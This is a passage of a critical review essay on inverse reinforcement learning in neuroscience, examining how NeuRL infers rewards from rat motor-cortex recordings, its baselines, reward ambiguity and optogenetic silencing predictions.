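| Logistic regression | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.10 |
| Random controller | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.10 |

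NeuRL was the most accurate on every measure. It had about 16 more exact matches than the classifier on rat 1's 104 trials and about 18 more on rat 2's 184. If we treat the trials as independent, these leads are about 2.4 and 2.0 standard errors, so NeuRL probably predicted better than the classifier.

The rivals did surprisingly badly, though. Within two bins, logistic regression was no better than the random controller for either rat.

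### How much time alone predicts

A trained rat usually releases the lever soon after the cue, so the time since the cue is enough to predict many releases. The rats that Alyahyay and colleagues trained got 88% of the long trials right, releasing the lever in one of the three bins of the response window. Always guessing the middle bin would therefore be right to within one bin on at least 88% of long trials.

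NeuRL's accuracy within one bin was 0.49 for rat 1 and 0.62 for rat 2. Unless these two rats performed much worse than the later ones, always guessing the same bin would have beaten NeuRL on this measure. The comparison is less clear for exact matches. If 88% of releases fall in three bins, the most common bin must contain at least 29% of all releases, and the sharp peak in reaction times suggests that its share is much higher. Kalweit and colleagues did not compare NeuRL with a model that uses only time.

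The classifiers in the single-trial test apparently also received the time since the press, because Kalweit and colleagues write that they added it to the same classifiers for the silencing experiment, as in the single-trial test. But a model can have this information and still use it poorly, particularly when a fixed threshold determines what counts as a prediction.

In the 100-trial example, the stored release probabilities exceed 0.6 only in bin 3. A model that used them would predict a release in bin 3 every time and be right on 54 of the 100 trials. Logistic regression on elapsed time has to fit a straight line to the log-odds, and the best line gives release probabilities of 0.10, 0.28, 0.58 and 0.83. The bin 3 probability is just below the 0.6 threshold, so the regression predicts bin 4 every time and is right on only 9 trials. Neither model uses neural activity, and most of the gap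 in accuracy comes from the difference between 0.58 and 0.6.

A flexible enough network in NeuRL could predict every training target perfectly from elapsed time alone, ignoring all 30 neurons. IAVI computes one reward per bin and action from all the training trials together, so the target for a given bin is the same whether the rat released the lever early, on time or late in that trial. Elapsed time identifies the bin, and therefore the target. In the 100-trial example, such a network would be right on 54 trials, the same number as the stored probabilities.

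The spikes could still help. If a firing pattern that usually appears after the cue came early on some trial, a network that responded to it might correctly predict an early release. But nothing in the training leads the network to use the spikes this way, because the clock already predicts the target better than they can.

### Does the reward add information about later steps?

Kalweit and colleagues explain NeuRL's advantage differently. They argue that a classifier uses only the action in the current bin, whereas the inferred reward also reflects the rat's later actions.

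The inferred reward contains future value, but the forward calculation subtracts it, so IAVI's rewards always reproduce the releases. If the network predicts the rewards perfectly, this calculation gives the release probability for each bin, which a classifier could have learned directly. An error in the predicted reward for a late bin also changes the predicted release probabilities for earlier bins.

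To support their explanation, they plotted the internal activity of the two neural networks. The points for NeuRL formed an orderly sequence in time, and those for the classifier did not. However, they plotted a running total for NeuRL and single bins for the classifier. A running total changes gradually from bin to bin even if the numbers added to it are unrelated, so the difference could come from the plotting method.

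They also point out that accepting predictions within two bins raised NeuRL's accuracy more than the classifier's, by 23 and 26 percentage points for the two rats against 16 and 18. But the random controller's accuracy rose by 25 and 34 points, so a large rise isn't evidence that a model has learned the order of events.

NeuRL may have used later spikes to predict the rat's current action. To compute the action values in bin 5, it needs predicted rewards for bins 6 to 11, which depend on the spikes in those bins. The classifiers use only the spikes in the current bin. Later spikes can indicate when the rat let go. Alyahyay and colleagues found that one group of movement neurons in the RFA was most active about 0.77 seconds after the release. Kalweit and colleagues don't explain which spikes they used for later bins. If they used the recorded ones, NeuRL had information that the classifiers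 lacked. In that case, using NeuRL to predict releases in real time, as they propose, would require predicting future spikes first.

A simpler explanation for the advantage is that NeuRL's targets are less noisy. The classifier learns from individual actions, and with about 30 sparse inputs and only 104 or 184 trials it can easily learn chance patterns. NeuRL learns from rewards computed from many trials, which averages out much of the chance variation. A researcher could test this explanation by training the same network to predict the log-odds of release in each bin, a target that is just as smooth but requires no reward, discount factor or backup rule. If that network predicted releases as well as NeuRL does, the reward would have added nothing to the prediction.

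A survival model would also be a fairer rival than either classifier. Statisticians use such models to predict when an event will happen, given that it has not happened yet. For the lever task, the model could be

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\alpha_t+\sum_i w_i x_{i,t}$$

where $p_t$ is the release probability in bin $t$, $x_{i,t}$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The separate number $\alpha_t$ for each bin lets the release probability rise and fall freely with time. If all the weights are 0, the model is the table of stored release probabilities, so fitting it with and without the neurons shows how much they add. With 30 neurons and 104 trials, a researcher would need to penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. The model gives a probability for every possible release time, so log-likelihood can replace the 0.6 threshold as the score.

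### More neurons than bins

The version of NeuRL that uses trial averages has only one set of firing rates per bin, so there are only eleven rewards to fit for each action. The weighted sum has 30 weights for rat 1 and 33 for rat 2. With more weights than rewards, least squares can fit all eleven rewards exactly, unless the average firing patterns are too similar. It could do the same with random numbers in place of the firing rates, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the neurons represent reward.

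The weights are not unique either. If two neurons have the same average rates, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predicted reward as weights of 3 and −2. Rat 1's weights could vary in at least 19 independent ways without changing the fit. As with IAVI's own equations, standard software returns the smallest solution, but its weights don't show what each neuron does. The choice of solution matters when researchers simulate silencing a neuron, because the predicted effect depends on that neuron's weight.

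Collecting more trials would not help, because the number of bins stays the same. A researcher could fit the weights to ten bins and predict the reward in the eleventh, but this test is easier to pass than it sounds. Alyahyay and colleagues found that 228 of the 240 neurons they recorded in the RFA changed their activity during the task. The combined activity of such neurons indicates how much of the trial has passed, so a model can use it to estimate the reward in the missing bin from the rewards in neighbouring bins.

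### Which reward should the neurons match?

The convention a researcher uses to pick one reward also determines which reward values neural activity is compared with. The table shows how strongly the activity of two imaginary neurons correlates with the rewards for releasing under sets A to D, all of which reproduce the 100-trial example exactly.

| Firing rate in bins 1 to 4 (spikes per second) | A | B | C | D |
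|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 6, 10, 18, 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

A researcher using IAVI would find that both neurons track the reward about equally well, while an economist, who would use D, would find that the second neuron tracks it perfectly and the first hardly at all.

The problem is worse because potential shaping produces other rewards that predict the same releases. Releasing ends the trial, so shaping can change the reward for releasing in each bin by any amount the researcher chooses, as long as the rewards for holding change to compensate. The researcher can therefore make the rewards for releasing match any neuron's average firing rates, or give them a correlation of −1 with those rates.

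A correlation that held for every reward that fits the behavior equally well would be much stronger evidence, but this is impossible for the rewards for releasing. All these rewards give the same gap between the action values of releasing and holding, which equals the log-odds of release. A neuron whose activity follows this gap is related to the rat's tendency to release the lever. That may be an important finding, but the researcher could have made it without inferring a reward.

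To find evidence that the neural activity is linked to reward itself, researchers would first have to rule out some of the candidate reward functions, for example by observing the same rat in changed versions of the task. They could then check whether the correlation holds for every remaining candidate.

### Controls for the rat recordings

A simple control for the single-trial test is to replace each trial's spikes with those from another trial, bin by bin, and keep the clock unchanged. This keeps each neuron's average activity in every bin but breaks any link between the spikes and the release on a particular trial. If NeuRL predicted just as well after the swap, its accuracy would come from the clock and the averages. The researchers should do the swap within sessions, so that differences between days don't affect the comparison.

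Testing the model on whole sessions left out of training would be harder. Kalweit and colleagues split all of a rat's trials into training and test sets, so trials in both sets could come from the same day, with the same thirst and electrode signals. In the week or more between sessions, an electrode may lose some neurons and pick up others, so researchers could test weights from an earlier session only on neurons they could identify in both sessions.

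The two hold times in the later experiment allow another test. By 0.8 seconds after the press, the cue has come on short trials but not on long ones. At that moment, a neuron that tracks the reward for releasing should therefore show different activity on short and long trials, while a neuron that tracks elapsed time should show the same activity on both.

Even this would not separate reward from movement, since the rat lets go of the lever when the reward is available. The RFA helps plan movements, so many of its neurons should become active around a release even if they don't represent reward. Researchers could compare releases with the same timing before and after devaluing the sugar water. The movement would be similar, but a neuron that represents the drink's value should respond less.

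Alyahyay and colleagues write that the action value "likely corresponds to activity in brain regions responsible for planning and movement", though they don't assume that the rat's brain works like the model. This is a separate claim about the brain, and it would need controls like these. Their main purpose is to generate hypotheses about groups of neurons that they can test by experiment, and that doesn't depend on this claim.

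### Inferring what a network of neurons does

In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) apply IRL to the neurons themselves. They treat each neuron as an agent that chooses whether to fire, with the other neurons and any outside input as its environment. The reward depends on the state of the whole network and represents which states are useful for the network's function, rather than food or drink.

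The method assumes that the neurons jointly maximise their average reward minus a "coding cost", which limits how much information each neuron's activity carries about the rest of the network and the input. For a network without outside input, this gives a formula for the reward of a state $\sigma$:

$$r(\sigma)=k\sum_i\log\frac{p(\sigma_i\mid\sigma_{/i})}{p(\sigma_i)}+C$$

Here $\sigma_i$ indicates whether neuron $i$ is firing, $\sigma_{/i}$ is the state of all the other neurons, and $k$ and $C$ are constants that don't affect how states rank. A state has a high reward if each neuron's activity is much more likely given the others' activity than it is on average.

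Unlike the rewards for the lever task, this reward is generally unique apart from its scale and an added constant. This is because Chalk and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the coding cost is the only constraint on the neurons. If the neurons also save energy by firing less, the inferred reward will include that saving.

The researchers tested the method on simulated networks. In one, eight neurons received a signal with two possible values, and the network was rewarded for firing exactly two spikes for one value and six for the other. This goal was hard to see from the responses of individual neurons, but the inferred reward revealed it. The researchers could then predict how the neurons would adapt if one value became rarer or a neuron died.

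The number of states doubles with each added neuron, so 30 neurons have about a billion. For larger networks, Chalk and colleagues simplify the model. This makes the reward ambiguous again, so they also add assumptions about its form. They compared three such assumptions on a simulated ring of 12 neurons. All three gave rewards reasonably close to the true one, but only two predicted how the neurons' responses would change when the coding cost rose. Predicting responses under new conditions was therefore a stricter test than similarity to the true reward, and researchers can also use it on real neurons, whose true reward is unknown.

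The method assumes that the network is already optimal and that it adapts to keep performing the same function when conditions change. Chalk and colleagues acknowledge that the results could be misleading if a real network is only approximately optimal, and that predicting its adaptation may require recordings from several environments.

### Comparisons with reward areas of the brain

Other researchers have studied brain areas with a better-established role in reward. In *Estimating Reward Function from Medial Prefrontal Cortex Cortical Activity*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2022) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of a rat learning which of two levers to press. They used inverse Q-learning, a method related to IAVI, to estimate an internal reward from the recordings.

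Tan and colleagues wanted to use the estimated reward to train brain-machine interfaces, which translate neural signals into movements of a device. Some of these interfaces learn by trial and error, so they need a signal that indicates success. A decoder trained with the estimated reward performed about as well as one trained with the external reward. This shows that the estimate is useful for training, but not that the rat's brain uses this reward, because a signal that only indicated whether the rat had pressed the correct lever might have worked just as well. The group has since developed the approach in *State-space Model Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Reward Function Estimation* (2023) and *Hidden Brain State-Based Internal Evaluation Using Kernel Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with the aim of helping paralysed people control prostheses.

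In these studies, the reward comes from the neural recordings. A more independent test is to infer the reward from behaviour alone and then compare it with brain activity. Lee, Oh and Ahn (2024), in *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit*, did this with ten people who played a driving game in a brain scanner. The players had to drive as fast as possible without crashing. Around the moments when they overtook another car, the inferred reward rose and fell much like activity in three parts of the striatum, a region involved in reward, with correlations of 0.49, 0.76 and 0.49.

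These correlations compare two smooth curves, averaged over all ten people, during the 24 seconds around overtaking. Neighbouring points on such curves are not independent, so large correlations can easily arise by chance. Overtaking also raised striatal activity in an analysis that did not use the inferred reward, so any quantity that peaked then might have correlated with that activity. In a second test, using crashes, striatal activity fell as the researchers expected, but its time course did not clearly follow the inferred reward. Lee and colleagues call the study preliminary and plan to recruit up to 50 people.

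*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly compares inferred reward with dopamine in freely moving mice. In its model, the mouse chooses which behaviour to do next, as in Ke and colleagues' analysis of mice in an open arena. The average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum at about 0.3, so it accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in dopamine.

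The method also recovered the shape of the dopamine distribution better than the other methods did. The researchers chose a skewed family of distributions because earlier studies had found that dopamine signals are skewed, so this is weaker evidence than the correlation. They claim only that the inferred reward is compatible with the behaviour under their assumptions, not that it is the mice's one true reward.

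Dopamine is also an awkward signal to compare with an inferred reward, because dopamine neurons respond to the reward prediction error. In the standard model, this error is

$$\delta=r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

This is the formula for potential shaping, with the value $V$ as the potential. Using an animal's prediction errors as rewards would therefore produce the same policy as using its original rewards. In 2023 Markowitz and colleagues found that a simulated agent could reproduce the mice's behaviour when it used their dopamine signals as its reward. We would expect this result whether dopamine represents reward or prediction errors.

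Prediction errors are useful to researchers because they depend less on convention than rewards do. In the 100-trial example, rewards A, B and C all give a prediction error of −1.386 for releasing in bin 2, although their rewards for that release are −0.418, −0.288 and −1.386. With the soft backup, the prediction error is the logarithm of the action's probability, or −1.609. A model of this kind therefore predicts that dopamine should be higher when an animal does what it usually does in that situation. For the mice, it would be useful to compare the correlation between dopamine and the logarithm of how often one action follows another. If that correlation were also about 0.3, the inferred reward would not have explained anything more than these frequencies do.

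Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, infer separate rewards for animals that forage together, and find different rewards for leaders and followers. They look for a representative reward that is compatible with the behaviour and don't claim to recover the true one. They propose using the inferred rewards, and the values and prediction errors that follow from them, to analyse neural recordings trial by trial. They name the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum among the likely places to find such signals, where earlier studies found activity related to subjective value.

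## Testing predictions by switching neurons off

Recordings can show that a neuron's activity correlates with the inferred reward, but researchers have to interfere with the neuron to find out whether it affects what the rat does. NeuRL lets them switch neurons off in the model and predict how the lever releases will change. They can then test the prediction by using light to silence the same kind of neuron in live rats.

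### Silencing a neuron in the model

In the version of NeuRL that fits a weighted sum of trial averages, Kalweit and colleagues set the activity of the chosen neurons to zero in the bins where the light would be on, and left the weights and the other neurons unchanged. They then computed new rewards from the weighted sum and used the forward calculation to predict new releases from those rewards.

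Suppose that each bin of the 100-trial example has one neuron that fires only in that bin, and that the weighted sum has no constant term. The weights can then match any set of rewards exactly, and silencing a neuron sets both rewards in its bin to 0. Rewards A to D all reproduce the original releases, and the table shows the release probabilities predicted for each.

| Reward | Bin 2, with its own neuron silenced | Bin 3, with its own neuron silenced | Bin 2, with bin 3's neuron silenced |
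|---|---|---|---|
| No silencing | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

All four rewards predict that silencing in bin 3, just after the cue, makes the rat slower to let go. For silencing in bin 2, before the cue, A, B and C predict more early releases, while D predicts fewer. With both rewards in bin 2 at 0, only the discounted value of bin 3 keeps the rat holding, and this is 0.549 under A but 2.079 under D. The observed releases don't determine the value of bin 3, so a researcher could obtain any predicted release probability between 0 and 1 by choosing a suitable potential. IAVI's zero-sum split therefore helps determine whether the model predicts more early releases or fewer.

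The last column shows a different problem. Silencing bin 3's neuron changes the releases in bin 2, before the light has come on, because the forward calculation passes the lower value of bin 3 back to earlier bins. The simulated rat behaves as if it knew the light was coming. In the experiments the light came on in only some trials, so a real rat could not have known this unless it could tell which trials those were. A researcher can avoid the problem by keeping the original action values until the light comes on.

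### Finding and silencing the right neurons

Alyahyay and colleagues in Freiburg wanted to study neurons whose cell bodies are in the RFA and whose axons, the long fibres that carry signals to other cells, end in the CFA. An electrode in the RFA picks up these neurons along with many others, so they identified them by phototagging. They injected three rats in the RFA with a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light hits it. The protein spread along the neurons' axons. When the researchers flashed light into the CFA for a millisecond, any RFA neuron with an axon there fired a spike that travelled backwards to its cell body, where the electrode recorded it.

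A neuron counted as tagged if at least 60% of the flashes made it fire, the resulting spikes came within 15 milliseconds, and their shape closely matched that of the neuron's ordinary spikes. Of 46 neurons, 21 met these criteria. Eleven of the 21 were more active while the rat was holding the lever ("preparation neurons"), and ten were more active after the cue ("movement neurons").

The team used two viruses to silence projecting neurons in live rats. The first virus, which they injected into the RFA, carried the gene for halorhodopsin, a protein that stops a neuron from firing while yellow light shines on it. This gene was inactive until an enzyme called Cre switched it on. They injected the second virus, which carried the gene for Cre, into the CFA, where it entered the axons and travelled back to the cell bodies. Only neurons that received both viruses could make halorhodopsin, so light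 in the RFA silenced the projecting neurons but not the neurons around them.

The two techniques need different light-sensitive proteins, and the team used different rats for each. The model therefore had to predict the behaviour of rats whose neural recordings were not in its data. This makes a successful prediction more impressive, but the absolute reaction times need not match.

### Reaction times in the 2022 study

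Kalweit and colleagues had tagged ten projecting neurons. Six fired more in the response window and three fired more during the hold, so the researchers expected silencing to matter most in the response window. In the main comparison, they silenced a random 60% of these neurons in the model because they estimated that the viruses would affect about that share. They also tried 80% and 100%, and the more neurons they silenced, the fewer releases fell within the response window.

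In the four live rats, the light came on in 25% of trials. Reactions were slower in both the rats and the model when it came on during the response window, but reaction times did not change significantly in either when it came on during the hold. The 2021 workshop version had reported only the slowing, so the hold-period test was a useful addition in principle.

However, the model could hardly have predicted anything but unchanged reaction times when neurons were silenced during the hold period. Silencing neurons before the cue leaves every reward after the cue unchanged, so a simulated rat that is still holding when the cue comes will respond exactly as it would have without the silencing. The live rats could have reacted differently, since a disturbance during the hold might have lasting effects. Their unchanged reaction times are therefore informative about the brain but provide little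 evidence about the inferred reward. Early releases would have been a more relevant measure, because silencing before the cue can change them in the model, but the 2022 paper compared only reaction times.

Logistic regression and the neural-network classifier, which were compared with NeuRL in the single-trial test, did not reproduce the experimental results. But they were trained on single time steps and a clock, whereas NeuRL was trained on trial averages. A classifier that relies mostly on the clock will predict much the same releases when its neural inputs are set to zero. NeuRL's weighted sum apparently had no clock, so all its information about time came from the neurons, and silencing them was bound to have a larger effect. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the same trial averages, without a clock.

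### Model and rats in the 2023 preprint

To make more detailed predictions, Alyahyay and colleagues silenced all 21 tagged neurons in the model, either for the last 0.5 seconds before the cue or for the first 0.5 seconds after it, and simulated 1,000 trials per condition. They also silenced the preparation neurons and the movement neurons separately. Then they silenced projecting neurons in four live rats during the same two periods, over ten sessions per rat.

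| Silencing | Measure | Model, all tagged neurons | Model, preparation neurons only | Model, movement neurons only | Live rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | Early releases | 16.6% fewer | 60% more | 26% fewer | 8.2% more |
| Before the cue | Reaction time | 15 ms faster | 55 ms faster | No significant change | No significant change |
| After the cue | Late trials | 9.3% more | No significant change | 92% more | No change in performance |
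| After the cue | Reaction time | 70 ms slower | 160 ms faster | 336 ms slower | About 20 ms slower |

The column for all tagged neurons is the one to compare with the live rats, because the viruses did not distinguish preparation neurons from movement neurons. Only the last row matches. The model predicted slower reactions after the cue, and the rats' average reaction time rose from 0.36 to 0.38 seconds. Late trials did not increase as predicted, and early releases increased when the model had predicted a decrease.

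Alyahyay and colleagues nevertheless say the experiment is in line with the predictions and validates NeuRL. They acknowledge the effects in the rats were "less drastic" and attribute this mainly to biological variability. Variability could explain a smaller effect, but not a significant effect in the opposite direction (p = 0.00008).

The direction of the change is in some doubt, because the preprint's main text describes an increase in early releases but the figure caption describes a decrease. The main text is probably right. It gives the size of the increase, and the paper later argues that RFA input to the CFA suppresses unwanted movements during the hold, which fits a rise in early releases when that input is missing. If the caption is right, the model predicted the direction correctly.

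The comparison is also less exact than it appears in the table. The simulated reaction times include late trials, but the rats' come from correct trials only, so some of the predicted 70 milliseconds reflects the extra late trials. For the rats, an early release counted only if it came in the last 0.5 seconds before the cue. The model's time bins also do not line up with the silencing periods, because 0.5 seconds is two and a half bins.

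Silencing neurons before the cue should not change how the model responds after it, so the 2022 null result was unsurprising, but the 15-millisecond effect in the second row is puzzling. The effect could come from a time bin that covers both sides of the cue, or from pooling the three simulated rats, because silencing may have changed how many trials each rat contributed.

### Why the early releases may have gone the other way

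In the model, silencing preparation neurons causes more early releases and silencing movement neurons causes fewer, so the predicted effect of silencing both depends on the balance between them. Early releases could therefore have risen in the live rats because the viruses reached more preparation neurons than movement neurons. But according to the model, a strong bias towards preparation neurons would also have made reactions after the cue faster, and the rats' reactions became slower.

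Another possibility is that the model is wrong to treat the neurons as independent. When it sets one neuron to zero, the others don't change. In a real brain, silencing a neuron changes the activity of the neurons it connects to. Alyahyay and colleagues observed this when they recorded from the CFA during the task. Silencing the projection made some CFA neurons more active and others less active, and 76 neurons showed no significant change until the light went off. NeuRL has no connections between neurons, so it cannot represent these effects.

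The choice of reward could also be responsible. In the 100-trial example, rewards that fit the same releases led to different predictions about whether silencing before the cue would cause more early releases. Researchers could check for this in the real data by repeating the simulation with several rewards that fit equally well. If the direction of the predicted effect depended on the reward, comparing the prediction with the rats' behavior would be a weak test of NeuRL.

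The light itself could also cause a release. A rat that sees the light or feels its warmth might take it as a signal to let go. Rats that receive the same light but have no halorhodopsin would show how large this effect is.

### Small p-values from simulated trials

The model predicts a 16.6% drop in early releases, with a p-value of about $10^{-111}$, and a 70-millisecond slowing, with a p-value of about $10^{-51}$. In the live rats, the p-value for the slowing was 0.044, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The model's smaller p-values do not make its predictions more certain than the experiment.

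White, Rassweiler and colleagues explain why in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. A p-value depends on the size of an effect and the number of observations, and researchers can add observations to a simulation with almost no extra effort, so "one can literally choose the desired p-value by setting the number of runs". Their main example is a model of rocky reefs in which researchers compared three descriptions of how lobsters hunt. With 24,000 runs in total, the difference was highly significant, but the researchers concluded that it hardly mattered.

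The 15-millisecond effect in the NeuRL simulations had a p-value of 0.003, but that value depends on how many trials were simulated. With the same rats, neurons, effect size and spread of reaction times, a quarter as many simulated trials would give a p-value of about 0.14, and four times as many would give about three in a billion.

White and colleagues add that the test checks for a difference the researcher already knows exists, because changing the model will change its output at least slightly.

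The predictions are uncertain mainly because the model is based on 21 tagged neurons from three rats, with one session each. Other neurons or trials might have given different weights and perhaps the opposite prediction. A bootstrap over the recorded trials and neurons would show how much the predictions vary.

Two results also look inconsistent. Silencing all tagged neurons after the cue raised late trials by 9.3% with a p-value of about $10^{-47}$, while silencing only the movement neurons raised them by 92% with a p-value of 0.014. With equal numbers of trials and the same starting rate, the larger increase should have had the smaller p-value. One of these figures may be a misprint, or the two percentages may have different baselines.

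### The peer-reviewed version

Alyahyay, Ammer and colleagues published the study in *Cell Reports* in June 2026 as *Mechanisms of premotor-motor cortex interactions during movement initiation*, with a slightly different title and more authors than the 2023 preprint. They do not mention IRL, NeuRL or an inferred reward in the abstract, whereas the preprint's abstract presented IRL as one of the main methods.

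The study seems to have kept some form of the preprint's modelling. Gabriel Kalweit and Joschka Boedecker, who helped to develop NeuRL, are still among its authors. According to AlphaGalileo's press release, Boedecker's team developed an AI model for the study that predicted which groups of neurons influence behaviour and how. That matches what NeuRL did in the preprint, but the press release does not name the method.

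The description of the neurons also changed. The preprint reported an almost even split between preparation and movement neurons in the projection, while the 2026 abstract states that the projection carries mainly pre-movement activity. These descriptions may differ less than they seem to, because the preprint classified neurons by whether they were more active before or after the cue. A neuron that fired between the cue and the release therefore counted as a movement neuron, even though its activity came before the movement.

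If the projection mainly carries preparatory signals, the preprint's simulation may have given movement neurons too much influence, which would help explain the wrong prediction for early releases. According to the 2026 abstract, silencing the projection affects behaviour about as much as silencing the RFA or the CFA alone, but the abstract does not give the direction of the effect.

The researchers now propose a "switching population hypothesis". During preparation, RFA neurons communicate with both excitatory and inhibitory CFA neurons. The rat can start to move only once RFA activity has shifted to neurons that communicate mainly with excitatory ones. This resembles the opposing roles NeuRL assigned to preparation and movement neurons, but the evidence in the press release comes from recordings and from light and electron microscopy. The hypothesis does not depend on the rat having any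 particular reward function.

### What silencing can show about the reward

A model can fit ordinary trials well and still have the wrong connections between brain areas, which silencing neurons can reveal. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two simulated brain circuits, each with two areas, A and B. B sent signals back to A in only one of the circuits, yet the two behaved almost identically until the researchers activated or silenced B.

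The team then fitted two kinds of artificial neural network to the ordinary activity of these circuits. One was standard, and the other had more realistic features, such as neurons that either excite or inhibit all their targets, and inhibitory neurons that connect only within their own area. The standard network matched new ordinary trials slightly better. But when the researchers disturbed area B, the standard network's predictions of how often area A would respond were wrong by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the realistic network. The realistic network also did better with recordings from live mice.

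A disturbance can thus reveal faults in a model that ordinary trials do not. But in that study, the faults were in the models' wiring, and none of the models had a reward function. NeuRL's prediction depends on the inferred reward, the weights that link neurons to it, the assumption that other neurons stay the same, and the softmax policy. If the prediction is wrong, at least one of these is wrong, but the error does not show which. The wrong prediction for early releases therefore does not refute the inferred reward.

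A correct prediction is just as hard to attribute to the reward. It is easy to predict that reactions will slow when researchers silence neurons that help to start a movement. *The Role of Striatum in Controlling Waiting during Reactive and Self-Timed Behaviors* found that permanent damage to the motor cortex lengthened reaction times without a lasting rise in premature responses. Permanent damage differs from silencing neurons with half a second of light, but a researcher could have used such a result to predict the slowing without inferring any reward.

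A direct model from neurons to actions could also have predicted the slowing. Reward C is just the log-odds of release, so fitting neurons to it amounts to fitting them to the rat's actions. In the 100-trial example, C predicts the same slowing in bin 3 as A and B do.

The rewards and a direct model differ in what they predict before the light comes on. This difference could be tested with a block of trials in which the light always comes on after the cue, so that the rat can learn to expect it. The direct model and C predict no change in early releases. A, B and D predict that the rat will let go early more often, because the response window has become less valuable. Their predictions for bin 2 are 0.30, 0.43 and 0.40, compared with the original 0.20.

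A rat might also start letting go sooner to make up for its slower paw. That would affect releases shortly before the cue but not a full second before it, because starting that early could not help the rat release in time. A rise in releases that early in the hold would be better evidence that the rat values the future as the model assumes.
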